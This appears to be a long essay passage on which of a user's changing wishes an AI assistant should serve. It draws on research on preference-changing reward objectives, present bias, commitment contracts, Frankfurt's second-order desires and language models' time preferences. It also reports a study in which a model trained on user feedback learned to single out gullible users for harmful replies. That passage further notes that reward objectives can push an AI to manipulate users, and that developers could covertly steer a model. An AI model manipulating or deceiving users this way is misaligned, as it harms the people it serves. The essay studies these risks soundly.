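| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Final reward | Convert him | Push him into poetry, then stop at the last step | News |
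| Myopic reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait, while the reader still trusts the feed |

The oddest result comes from optimizing final reward in Derek's case. The assistant stops at the last step, presumably so that Derek becomes ambitious again in time to approve of his years as a poet. The other four of the eight objectives also have failures. One is based on how the person would have changed without the AI, another bars the AI from altering that course, a third relies on one privileged self, and the fourth requires that no self be worse off than if the AI had done nothing.

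### Is real-time reward right after all?

In the table, real-time reward gives the wrong result only for Bob, and a determined defender could argue that it gets Bob right too. If Bob gets 100 points from every step after he changes, perhaps a long and satisfying life as a conspiracy theorist does outweigh one bad moment.

This defense depends on the assumptions that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments and that a point means the same to both Bobs. Nobody has a good way to check the second assumption, and either Bob could exaggerate his scores. Unchanged Bob, knowing that changed Bob's scores will outweigh his over a long horizon, could raise his objection from −100 to −100,000. Changed Bob could then raise his own score, and neither would have a reason to stop.

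Carroll and colleagues have a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on disliking conspiracy theories. Suppose a person's ordinary self gives the AI 5 points when it does nothing and 0 when it influences them, while their influenced self gives 25 and 20 for the same actions. Both selves prefer that the AI do nothing. Yet over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 points, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An AI that maximizes real-time reward will therefore influence the person against the wishes of both selves, because the influenced self gives higher scores.

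Someone who thinks the scores measure happiness may accept this result, since the person ends up happier. But if the assistant is supposed to serve preferences, it is hard to see whose preference it is serving.

### How closely real systems fit

Carroll and colleagues loosely match common training methods to these objectives. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward, because they add up clicks and similar signals, each from the user as they are at that moment. Most recommenders in use when the paper was written optimized only for the next item, which is closer to myopic reward.

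Standard RLHF resembles serving the final self if each "step" produces a single token, which is a word or piece of a word. If each step produces a whole reply, the same training resembles myopic reward, because it usually optimizes only for a good rating on the next reply. Small design choices also matter. A thumbs-up button after every reply would push a system trained on whole conversations toward real-time reward, and a single button at the end would push it toward final reward.

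Even these loose matches depend on assumptions that real data rarely meet. The AI must be able to tell the person's cognitive state from the record of the interaction, people in the same cognitive state must change in the same ways, and training must cover enough people and situations. Otherwise the reward model blends many people's judgments from different moments, and the result may not match anyone's view. Raters also often judge conversations they took no part in, which gives the AI an incentive to win over the rater, with any effect on the user a by-product.

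The worry about feedback has some experimental support. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes training a small language model on feedback from simulated users, some of them in therapy conversations. Even when harmful replies could get good feedback from only 2% of users, the model learned to identify those users from hints about their character and gave them harmful replies, while behaving normally with everyone else. The hints were probably clearer than in real life, because the researchers had another model write these users as gullible or overdependent. The result is also about people whose approval is easy to win, not about changing what people want.

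Other methods follow the current self more closely. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports training models continually on their conversations with users. When the researchers reversed a user's preferred writing style, the model soon dropped the old style and adopted the new one. When they introduced three compatible preferences one after another over 1,500 interactions, the model learned each new one and kept the earlier ones. This makes lock-in less likely. But the researchers decided what the users preferred and when that changed, so the model had no chance to cause the kind of preference change that makes real-time reward a problem.

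### Extensions and criticism

People in a DR-MDP can score what the AI does but can't directly score a change in themselves. Bob can give −100 to an exposure, but he can't specify that he would accept becoming a conspiracy theorist through his own reading and not through a feed meant to influence him. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward functions score the move from one reward function to another.

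Kanwal and Tran agree that nobody can say what an aligned AI would do without first deciding which of a person's changing preferences count. But they object that looking for a policy that every possible self accepts makes alignment trivial, since often the only such policy is to do nothing. They would have the AI's goal cover how preferences change, limiting how far the AI may influence people and favoring changes that people endorse on reflection. This could distinguish Diana's trainer from Bob's feed, which the scores alone can't do. But developers would have to set the limits and decide what counts as reflection, and people who disagree about Diana will probably disagree about those too.

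Other researchers have extended the problem beyond a single user and a single task. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* examines how the strength of alignment across a population interacts with a changing environment, the structure of social networks and differences between individuals. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) raises the question for AI companions, which could cater to what users want now or challenge them for their long-term benefit. Over years of companionship, the AI has many chances to influence the person who is judging it.

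*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgments shift while an AI is learning from them, developers should decide whether to use the earlier judgments, the latest ones or some combination based on why the judgments shifted. If people have thought more and formed a settled view, the later judgments should count. If they have stopped weighing all the information in front of them, there is a case for ignoring the shift. If their views are still forming, it may be best to keep asking them. Developers can't distinguish these cases from a record of what people preferred and when, so they would also have to collect evidence about how each change came about.

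## Which wish should an assistant follow when a person gives in to temptation?

On Monday, a man has his assistant book a gym session for the next day. On Tuesday, he asks it to cancel. He isn't ill, nothing else has come up, and he knew on Monday how tiring the session would be. The assistant did nothing to change his mind.

A small calculation can reproduce his behavior. Suppose exercise takes 6 points of effort on the day and brings 8 points of better health later, and he counts everything after today at half its value. On Monday, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the session is worth 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 1, and he books it. On Tuesday, the effort is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit still counts at half. The session is now worth 0.5 × 8 − 6 = −2, so he wants to cancel.

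### Why the plan reverses

Economists usually assume *exponential discounting*, in which each further day of delay reduces the value of a payoff by the same proportion. Suppose the man multiplied a payoff's value by 0.9 for each day of delay, and the benefit came the day after the session. The session would be worth 0.9 × 8 − 6 = 1.2 on Tuesday and 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 on Monday. He would want to go on both days, though slightly less on Monday.

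*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) showed that when the weight people give a pleasure depends on how far away it is, they will in general keep to their plans only if they discount exponentially, that is, at a constant rate. With any other pattern, they will sometimes abandon a plan even though everything turned out as they expected. Caring about a date for its own sake, as when someone looks forward to champagne on their birthday, needn't upset their plans.

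The man in the example follows a pattern called *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which Phelps and Pollak introduced in 1968 and David Laibson made popular in the 1990s. If u is how good each period is for the person, then the value of the future as seen from period t is

U(t) = u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + …].

Here δ is the ordinary, constant discount factor, and β is an extra factor that applies equally to everything after the present. Discounting is exponential when β is 1 and present-biased when β is below 1. The man has β = 0.5 and δ = 1.

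O'Donoghue and Rabin write in *Doing It Now or Later* that almost anyone asked in February would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. But when April 1 comes, most of us are inclined to put it off.

### A planner and many doers

In these models, the person at each moment is a separate "self" with its own preferences. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981) describes a farsighted *planner*, who cares about the whole of life, and a series of *doers*, who each care only about the present. The planner can influence the doers through guilt or limit their choices with rules, such as never borrowing to pay for a vacation.

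In his essays on what he called self-command, Thomas Schelling was more interested in the people whom the two selves ask for help. He described women who ask their obstetrician to withhold anesthesia during delivery. The doctor may suggest leaving a mask within reach, but some women refuse even that because they expect they would use it. If such a patient then begs for the gas, the doctor has two sincere requests from her and must disobey one.

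The models describe this conflict but don't show which side is right. The name "planner" makes one side sound wiser, but the mathematics would be the same with the names swapped. Strotz saw nothing clearly irrational in being at odds with one's later self, as long as one takes the conflict into account. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that judging what is best for such a person is "in principle problematic", because a change in behavior may please some selves and displease others.

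People also differ in whether they see the conflict coming. A *naive* person expects to stick to today's plan, while a *sophisticated* person knows that they won't. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) illustrate the difference with a gym membership that is worth buying only if the buyer then exercises. At the start, both would like to buy the membership and use it. The naive person buys it but goes home without exercising. The sophisticated person foresees that they wouldn't exercise, so they don't buy it. A *resolute* person, who starts with the same preferences and sticks to them whatever happens, buys it and exercises.

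Foresight can even make things worse. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, someone has a coupon for one film on any of the next four Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order, and the person again counts later pleasures at half. A naive person waits until the third week, then takes the 8 because the last film seems worth only 6.5. A sophisticated person knows in week two that they would give in a week later, so waiting seems worth only 4 and they would take the 5. Foreseeing that choice in week one, they compare 3 now with 2.5 for waiting and go to the worst film immediately. An assistant that only warns people about their weak will could therefore leave some of them worse off.

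### How economists break the tie

O'Donoghue and Rabin generally favor the *long-run view*, which goes by what the person would want for their future behavior if they were fully informed. In the model, this means ignoring β, so the gym session is worth 8 − 6 = 2 and the man should go. His selves on Sunday, Saturday and every earlier day would agree with Monday's self, and only Tuesday's self objects. But Tuesday's self is also the only one who has to do the exercise, and it's easy for the others to favor effort they won't have to make.

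A more cautious standard supports a change only when every self prefers it. Suppose the benefit of exercise could be any number b, while the effort stays at 6. Monday's self wants to go if b is more than 6, but Tuesday's self counts only half the benefit, so he wants to go only if b is more than 12. If b is between 6 and 12, the two selves disagree and the standard gives no recommendation. The man's case falls in this range, so the assistant still has to decide whether to cancel the session without help from the standard.

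Unanimity among a person's selves is a more useful guide when the person keeps putting something off. Suppose a chore takes effort valued at 6 on the day it is done and brings a benefit valued at 16 later, with no penalty for waiting. To someone who halves the value of everything after today, doing it today is worth 0.5 × 16 − 6 = 2, but doing it tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (16 − 6) = 5. A naive person, who expects to follow through, keeps choosing tomorrow and never does the chore, even though each day they would rather do it immediately than never. An assistant that points out that they have said "tomorrow" nine times helps all of those selves.

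The third approach is to discard choices made in error. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed respecting a person's choices except where there is independent evidence, for example about attention or memory, that the person misunderstood the options. This works well for someone who misread a price. But the man on Tuesday knows what he is giving up. If he made an error, it was probably on Monday, when he booked the session because he wrongly expected to go. Such errors can be expensive. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006) found that American gym members on a monthly contract paid more than $17 per visit on average, when they could have bought passes at $10 a visit.

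So according to the long-run view, the same man should exercise. The unanimity view doesn't settle whether he should, and his only mistake may have been booking in the first place.

### When the planner is too strict

A person's plan can be worse than the temptation to break it, though many people would side with the self who made the plan. Someone with an eating disorder may have a long-standing plan to skip dinner, and giving in means eating it. Philosophers call acting against one's own judgment of what is best *akrasia*, and it is usually considered a failing. But in Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping slavery, and most readers are glad that he can't bring himself to do it.

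Plans can also be too strict in ordinary life. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan (2006) found that people's guilt about choosing pleasure over work or thrift faded with time, while their regret about missing out grew. An assistant that judged decisions by how people felt the next morning would recommend more self-denial than one that judged them by how people felt years later.

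The planner may also lack information. On Monday, the man can only imagine how tired he will feel on Tuesday. If the effort turns out to be 9 instead of 6, canceling is right even on the long-run view, because 8 − 9 is negative. The assistant sees the same request whether the effort is 6 or 9.

### What a record of choices cannot show

Studying what a person has done over many months may not settle which wish an assistant should follow. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their behavior, usually assumes that people choose what they want, apart from random mistakes. Under that assumption, someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit would appear to value smoking, and more data would only strengthen that conclusion.

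In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a method that infers preferences from behavior while allowing for present bias and false beliefs. Their test case is a person looking for lunch in a small town with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. In one scene, the person heads toward the cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. Someone who wanted donuts all along would have gone to the nearer branch, so the route suggests that the person preferred the cafe and gave in to temptation. In another scene, the person takes a longer route to the cafe, apparently to avoid passing the donuts.

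The researchers then ran the method on three lunches, two at the donut store and one at the cafe by the longer route. It estimated a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the cafe. A version that did not model present bias inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. Of 50 people shown the same lunches, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points, so they were about evenly split.

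In a separate experiment, 120 people who had already seen the person choose the cafe twice gave their highest ratings to explanations based on temptation. People who lacked that history and weren't sure the person knew which shops were open more often thought the person had made a mistake or liked one donut store better.

Knowing how strongly a person discounts the future doesn't settle which wish an assistant should follow. Each row below describes someone who values later payoffs at half their worth and is deciding on Tuesday whether to go to the gym.

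| Effort today | Benefit later | Value on Tuesday | Value on the long-run view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

All three cancel with equal conviction, but exercise is good for the first, makes no difference to the second and is bad for the third. The Monday booking is evidence that the assistant isn't dealing with the third person, who seems to have no reason to book a session that isn't worth the effort. It isn't conclusive, because that person may simply enjoy making plans.

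Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result. When someone doesn't discount exponentially, many different sets of preferences fit their behavior equally well, even given unlimited data and full knowledge of how they discount. In nearly all the settings Skalse and Abate consider, a consistent planner would act differently under some of these preferences than under others. So the assistant can't work out what the man would do without present bias from his bookings and cancellations alone. It could ask him, but it would have to choose when, because his answer may differ between Monday and Tuesday.

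### Asking to be refused

Some people settle the question in advance. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the sirens without steering toward them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz called this strategy *precommitment* and put the passage at the head of his paper. With a self-binding instruction, a user likewise asks an assistant to refuse certain later requests, as Alice did with fast food.

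Such an instruction can serve the person who gives it by their present standards. In the film example, a sophisticated person goes to the worst film in week one because they don't trust themselves to wait. If an assistant would hold the coupon until week four, waiting would be worth half of 13, or 6.5, instead of the 3 they get by going now. They would gladly hand it over, even with their present bias, but in week three they will want it back.

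Commitment contracts, in which people restrict their own options or agree to a penalty, show how well holding people to their earlier wishes works in practice. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank an account that locked their money until a date or a savings goal they chose. It paid no extra interest, yet 202 of them (28.4%) opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a control group. Women whose survey answers showed present bias were more likely to sign up.

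Quitting smoking is a harder test. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account in which they deposited money for six months and lost it to charity if they then failed a urine test for nicotine. Only 11% accepted. Still, smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass at six months than those who didn't, and 3.4 to 5.7 points more likely to pass surprise tests at 12 months, when no money was at stake. That is a large effect relative to the control group's quit rate of roughly 9% to 15%. But 66% of those who signed the contract failed and lost their deposits.

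Many people gained nothing from binding themselves, which these averages don't show. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2015) reports that half of the 202 people with the locked savings account never made a second deposit. Of the 62 who had chosen a savings goal instead of a date, six reached it within a year. John also ran an experiment with 913 low-income people in the Philippines, offering some of them an account that required regular deposits, with a self-chosen penalty for missing them. The offer raised average savings about four times as much as an account that only restricted withdrawals. But 55% of those who signed up defaulted and paid a penalty, typically about a day's wage.

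John argues that people knew they had a problem but underestimated it. About 80% chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed, which was too small to keep them saving. People who were more aware of their present bias were less likely to sign up and, if they did, less likely to default. Bad luck is a weaker explanation, because nearly everyone either stopped right after the opening deposit or finished the plan. The data also gave some support to two other explanations, overoptimism about income and conflict within households.

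In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested whether people who ask for commitment want it. They offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they went to the gym often enough over four weeks. The second offer can't pay more than the first, so the obvious reason to take it is to push oneself to go. It was taken by 64% of members when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16. But the researchers also offered $80 on condition that members went less often than the target, and between 27% and 34% took that. About half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less.

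A plan for self-control can't explain why someone would take both contracts. Many members were probably accepting whatever was on offer or misjudging what it was worth to them. When the researchers told some members how often they had gone, and that people at this gym tended to overestimate their future visits, fewer of them signed up to go more. The 12-visit contract added about 3.5 visits, but the researchers estimated that, even on the long-run view, people who took the contracts lost between about $8 and $19 on average. They also estimated an average β of 0.55, close to the gym example's 0.5, while members acted as though they expected theirs to be 0.84.

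These results count against an assistant treating every "don't let me" as an expression of the user's deeper will. But they don't show that refusals would do as much harm as the contracts, because most of the losses came from forfeited money. A user whose assistant declines to order a pizza only has to go without it or take ten minutes to order it elsewhere.

### Self-binding in psychiatry

Psychiatry has dealt with the same problem at much higher stakes. In a self-binding directive, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, someone with an illness that comes and goes, such as bipolar disorder, asks while well to be treated during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analyzed answers from 565 people in Britain who said they had bipolar disorder, 82% of whom endorsed the idea. Most of those who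 endorsed it pointed to a predictable change in their thinking when they became unwell. The respondents had volunteered for an online survey, so the share among all patients may differ.

These people have usually been through several episodes, so they know what they will say during the next one and what they will think of it afterward. Once they recover, they can also confirm or withdraw the directive, which people with advanced dementia cannot do. A gym member's reluctance to exercise on Tuesday is much weaker grounds for overriding a refusal than mania is. Directives also typically describe the warning signs of an episode and the treatment the person accepts, and a clinician judges whether the signs are present. An assistant that both decided whether the user was giving in to temptation and enforced the refusal would have more power than either the patient or the clinician has under a directive.

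### What would make such an instruction worth honoring

A user who gives a self-binding instruction is asking for an exception to the usual rule that their later instruction wins. The exception is reasonable only if the user foresaw the later request and meant to rule it out. The instruction therefore needs a definite scope, which "Don't order me takeout after ten at night, even if I insist" has and "help me be healthier" lacks. The assistant can check the scope when the user gives the instruction, by asking what it should do if they say tomorrow that they have changed their mind. Many of the gym members who committed to going both more and less might have dropped one contract if someone had read both back to them.

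The instruction should come from the user, not from a partner or relative with access to the account. It also shouldn't cover requests that the company has its own reasons to refuse. A user might sincerely ask an assistant never to let them cancel their subscription, but the company could hardly be trusted to enforce that fairly.

An expiry date protects users from plans they have outgrown, which matters because people tend to underestimate how much they will change. The smoking contract lasted six months, and its effect was still visible six months after it ended, so a commitment needn't be permanent to help. Ending a commitment on a set date is also safer than ending it when a goal is met. John notes that clients who locked their money until they reached a savings target, and then stopped saving, could have it tied up indefinitely. The first term should perhaps be very short, such as a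 week, so that users know what it is like to be refused before they decide whether to renew. According to Carrera and colleagues, a study of data-entry workers by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) found that choosing commitment was linked to self-control problems only after workers had tried the contracts repeatedly.

Finally, users need a way to drop the rule that they are unlikely to use just because they are tempted. A cooling-off period provides one, and the assistant doesn't have to work out whether a user is tempted or has changed their mind. In the gym example, suppose the assistant agrees to drop the rule, but only from the next day. Asking no longer gets the man out of today's session, so he decides based on tomorrow's, which he still values at 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 1, and he keeps the rule. If he has really changed his mind about exercise and its benefit to him has fallen to 4, tomorrow's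 session is worth 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1, and he drops the rule.

A delay works only if the temptation passes before the delay ends. Hunger passes in an evening, but low mood can last a month. A delay is also wrong in an emergency, so the savings account in the Philippines let clients withdraw early for a hospital stay, a death in the family or a move away from the area, if they brought documents. After six months, no client had done so. An assistant could accept the user's word instead of asking for documents. Some people would lie to get their pizza, but letting them have it is a smaller mistake than keeping someone who is ill from their money.

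### How patient are language models?

When a user hasn't left any instruction, the assistant's advice may reflect a time preference of its own. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of giving language models a standard questionnaire of choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. The models discounted the future between three and eight times less steeply than people do. At the human rate the paper cites, $100 in a month is worth about $72 today, compared with about $87 at the steepest of the models' rates.

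This patience was not stable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made one small model more present-biased and a somewhat larger one more patient. The researchers also tested whether 30 models could apply a deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, when the money had to arrive within one to five years, so only the first option met the deadline. Qwen3-4B, the small model the researchers studied most closely, chose the second option about half the time, mostly depending on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and the smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed when the deadline was further away.

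The researchers could also change the small model's patience by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which multiplied its odds of preferring the long-term answer by about 3.4. A developer could use this method to match a user's own priorities, or to make a shopping site's assistant a little less patient. A user would have trouble noticing either change.

Telling a model whether to focus on the present or the future works less reliably. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models by telling them to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then having them choose between a few cents now and slightly more later. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted their choices strongly in the instructed direction. Those two also chose patiently when told simply to act as an AI. Some others, including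 GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future. All of these models are now old, and newer ones probably follow such instructions better.

If current assistants share this patience, they may side with Monday's self more often than the user would, even on calmer days. Both studies had models choose between sums of money, which is only indirect evidence of how they would advise a tired man about exercise. A developer could test their advice by giving a model his Monday and Tuesday messages in different orders, varying how tired he says he is, and counting how often it tries to talk him out of canceling.

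## Does it help to ask what an addict wants to want?

The man who cancels his gym session on Tuesday may wish, as he cancels, that he felt like going. If he does, the assistant needn't choose between what he wanted on Monday and what he wants on Tuesday, because on Tuesday he already rejects the desire behind his request. An assistant that serves present preferences could then give weight to what he now wants to want.

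In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory of free will on this kind of inner division. He called an ordinary desire to do something a *first-order desire*. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. A *second-order volition* is a specific kind of second-order desire, in which the person wants a certain desire to be the one that moves them to act. To show the difference, Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them. The doctor wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, so an assistant that supplied the drug would have misunderstood the doctor's wish.

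### Three addicts with the same request

Frankfurt described three people with the same addiction, who all take the drug whenever they crave it. The *unwilling addict* hates the addiction and fights it every time. The *willing addict* is delighted with it. The *wanton* has desires but no second-order volitions, so he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt counted animals and very young children as wantons, and thought that adults sometimes act as wantons too.

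If each of them asked for help getting the drug, and legality were not an issue, an assistant that served second-order volitions would refuse the unwilling addict and offer help with quitting. Refusing may not be enough, since stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous. The assistant would help the willing addict get the drug. If his craving began to fade, it would also help him revive it, because Frankfurt stipulated that he would want to. The wanton has no second-order volitions, so the assistant would need some other rule, such as serving the strongest desire.

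All three addicts may type the same message, so to tell them apart the assistant would have to ask or rely on what it already knows about them. Most everyday requests also resemble the wanton's. Someone who asks for a comedy tonight seldom has a view about whether they should act on that desire. Doing what the person asks should therefore remain the default, and second-order volitions justify at most an exception when the person objects to the desire behind the request.

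Frankfurt was trying to explain freedom and responsibility, not to say whom to help. Scanlon points out that the willing addict is responsible for taking the drug even though he isn't free to have a different will. *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (2017), published in the philosophy journal *Mind*, defends Frankfurt's verdicts. It starts from the thought that both addicts lack control but only the willing one expresses himself in what he does. Even if that is correct, a desire can express who someone is and still be a bad one to serve.

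### Why should the second desire outrank the first?

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked whether someone could be a wanton about their own second-order desires, indifferent to which of them prevails. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to abstain, and wants to act on the desire to abstain. That last desire supports abstaining, but it is still only a desire, and Watson saw no reason why it should settle the matter. Appealing to a third-order desire would raise the same problem again, and so on forever.

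Frankfurt had anticipated this regress. He replied that when a person commits decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question. Watson found this reply either lame or a concession that decisive commitment, rather than the orders of desire, ends the regress, since people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

Watson thought that people usually do this by asking what is worth doing. He identified a person's values with the principles and aims they would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as making for a good life. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. Watson's approach helps an assistant because "Do you think it's worth it?" is easier to answer than "Do you want to want it?" But the assistant must still judge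 whether the person is in a cool moment. Watson noted that some desires influence a person's judgment while they last, so a drinker may sincerely call the next drink worthwhile, but only while craving it.

Frankfurt kept revising his answer for decades. In one version, he compared commitment to checking a sum, where the person stops once they decide that more checking would only confirm the result. In his lecture notes *Identification*, Holton (2009) objects that this doesn't fit a conflict between desires, where the person simply embraces one and makes the other an "outlaw". Such decisions can also be inconsistent. Someone might side with their career over their family, their family over their painting, and their painting over their career. If each losing desire is permanently excluded, the one that remains depends on which two they compared first.

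*Taking Ourselves Seriously* (Frankfurt, 2005) presents the aim as *wholeheartedness*, in which no higher-order desire opposes a person's motive. On this view, a desire that the person rejects gives them no reason to act. A loving father who feels a sudden urge to kill his son has no reason to do it, not even a weak one that is outweighed. Frankfurt also appealed to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of restlessness or resistance toward one's motives. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that these ideas stop the regress, but argues that identification demands too much of a person and satisfaction too little.

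The weakness of satisfaction matters more for an assistant. People may stop resisting a desire because they have thought it through, because they are tired, or because someone has worn them down. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, traces the failure to Frankfurt's reliance on the person's own attitudes, which a skilled manipulator would change. Frankfurt didn't think the origin of an attitude mattered. In a note to the 1971 paper, he considered a willing addict whom someone else had deliberately addicted, and held both people fully responsible for the drug-taking. That may be right about responsibility, but here the assistant could be the one creating the desire. If a news digest can make a man want crime stories, a more effective one could probably make him glad to want them, and his second-order volition would then count in favor of showing him more. According to the Stanford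 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, philosophers' favorite threats to autonomy are brainwashing and addiction. Frankfurt's theory deals well with unwilling addiction but badly with brainwashing.

### When the impulse is better than the principle

In Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn sets out to report Jim, lies to the slave catchers to protect him, and then scolds himself for being weak. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves moral credit. Time with Jim on the raft has led him to see Jim as a person like himself, and this moves him even though he accepts no principle that would justify it. An assistant that served Huck's second-order volitions would have helped him turn Jim in if he had asked for help doing his duty. Watson's test does no better, because in a cool moment Huck would have said that helping a slave escape was wrong.

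Arpaly also describes a case in which no one is harmed. Emily believes that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry, but she grows restless and sad, and she quits on impulse, calling herself lazy. But the program doesn't suit her talents or character, and she was responding to this emotionally before she recognized it.

Watson gave a harder example of a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no value in acting on them. An assistant that deferred to his higher-order desires or stated values would help him suppress his sexual desires. But Watson also recognized that some of what sounds like a value is only upbringing. A person taught that divorce is always wicked may still feel guilty at the thought of it when they no longer see any reason to stay married. Guilt and moral language accompany both real values and the effects of upbringing, so the assistant can't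 tell them apart by how strongly the person speaks.

These cases count against assuming that every lapse goes against a person's real self, though they don't show that impulses are usually wiser than principles. Frankfurt himself allowed that people can form second-order volitions without serious thought. If Emily had asked an assistant to keep her studying, it could have mentioned that she had dreaded every lab session since October, and asked whether the problem was her willpower or the plan.

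### Two economic models of the same addict

Economists have mostly modeled addiction without second-order desires. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) treated the addict as carrying out a consistent plan to maximize utility over time. In their model, past use makes present use more valuable, and the person knows this before starting.

A small example shows how such a plan could work. Suppose that a drug gives a man 3 points of pleasure in the first year. In the second year, tolerance reduces the pleasure to 1 point, but quitting would bring withdrawal that takes away 4 points. If he first tries the drug in the second year, he gets 3 points then. Using it in both years gives him 3 + 1 = 4, starting late gives him 3, never using it gives him 0, and using it once and then quitting gives him 3 − 4 = −1. So he starts immediately and continues. In the second year he enjoys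 the drug less than before, yet going without it would leave him 5 points worse off than using it, compared with 3 if he had never used it. He has made no mistake, and an assistant that refused to help him would make him worse off.

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) assume that addicts' drug use is frequently a mistake. In their model, past use makes a person sensitive to cues, such as the sight of a bar. A cue can put the person in a "hot" mode, in which they take the drug regardless of what they would prefer. Bernheim and Rangel also assume that addicts understand this about themselves and try to manage it, for example by avoiding the bar. If the model is right, an assistant should not defer to a request made in the hot mode and should help the person avoid the cues.

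| Who asks for the drug | Serving second-order volitions | Becker and Murphy | Bernheim and Rangel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | Refuse | Supply it | Refuse if a cue set off the request |
| Willing addict | Supply it, and keep the craving alive | Supply it | Refuse if a cue set off the request |
| Wanton | No answer | Supply it | Refuse if a cue set off the request |

The usual test of rational addiction is whether people use less today when they expect higher prices later. Gruber and Köszegi (2001) showed in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* that earlier evidence for this was fragile, then found better evidence. Smokers cut down when their state had passed a cigarette tax increase that hadn't yet taken effect. But Gruber and Köszegi pointed out that people with present bias can also look ahead, so the finding doesn't show that smokers are following a plan they would stick to. Becker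 and Murphy's addict would have no reason to avoid cues or ask anyone to lock the drug away, but many real addicts do both.

That favors Bernheim and Rangel's model for at least some addicts. Letting an assistant diagnose a hot mode whenever it disapproved of a request would still be risky. If addicts know their own cues, as the model's third premise holds, the assistant can reduce that risk by asking about the cues while the user is calm and agreeing on what to do when they arise. Such an agreement amounts to a self-binding instruction with a definite scope.

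### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found evidence that the brain partly separates wanting something from enjoying it. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, and researchers use this as a sign that they enjoy it. Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, wouldn't seek food but still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths. In another experiment, a drug that raised dopamine made rats work harder for sugar when they encountered a cue for it, but didn't make them lick their lips more.

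Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed that addictive drugs make the wanting system lastingly oversensitive, so that cues can set off cravings long after withdrawal has ended. This craving differs from the one in the worked example, where the man likes the drug less but continues because stopping would hurt. If Berridge and Robinson are right, a person may crave something they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy, and the strength of a request is a poor guide to how much granting it would help them.

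Still, wanting something you don't enjoy much isn't necessarily a mistake. People train for marathons and sit with dying relatives without enjoying it much, and many would say they want to want to do these things. An assistant has more reason to hesitate when someone strongly wants something, gets little enjoyment from it and also wishes they didn't want it.

### Phones and time limits

*Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports an experiment that tested for habit and self-control problems in about 2,000 American smartphone users. For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants to spend less time on social media, YouTube and web browsers, and this group cut its use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that the earlier use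 had been partly habit.

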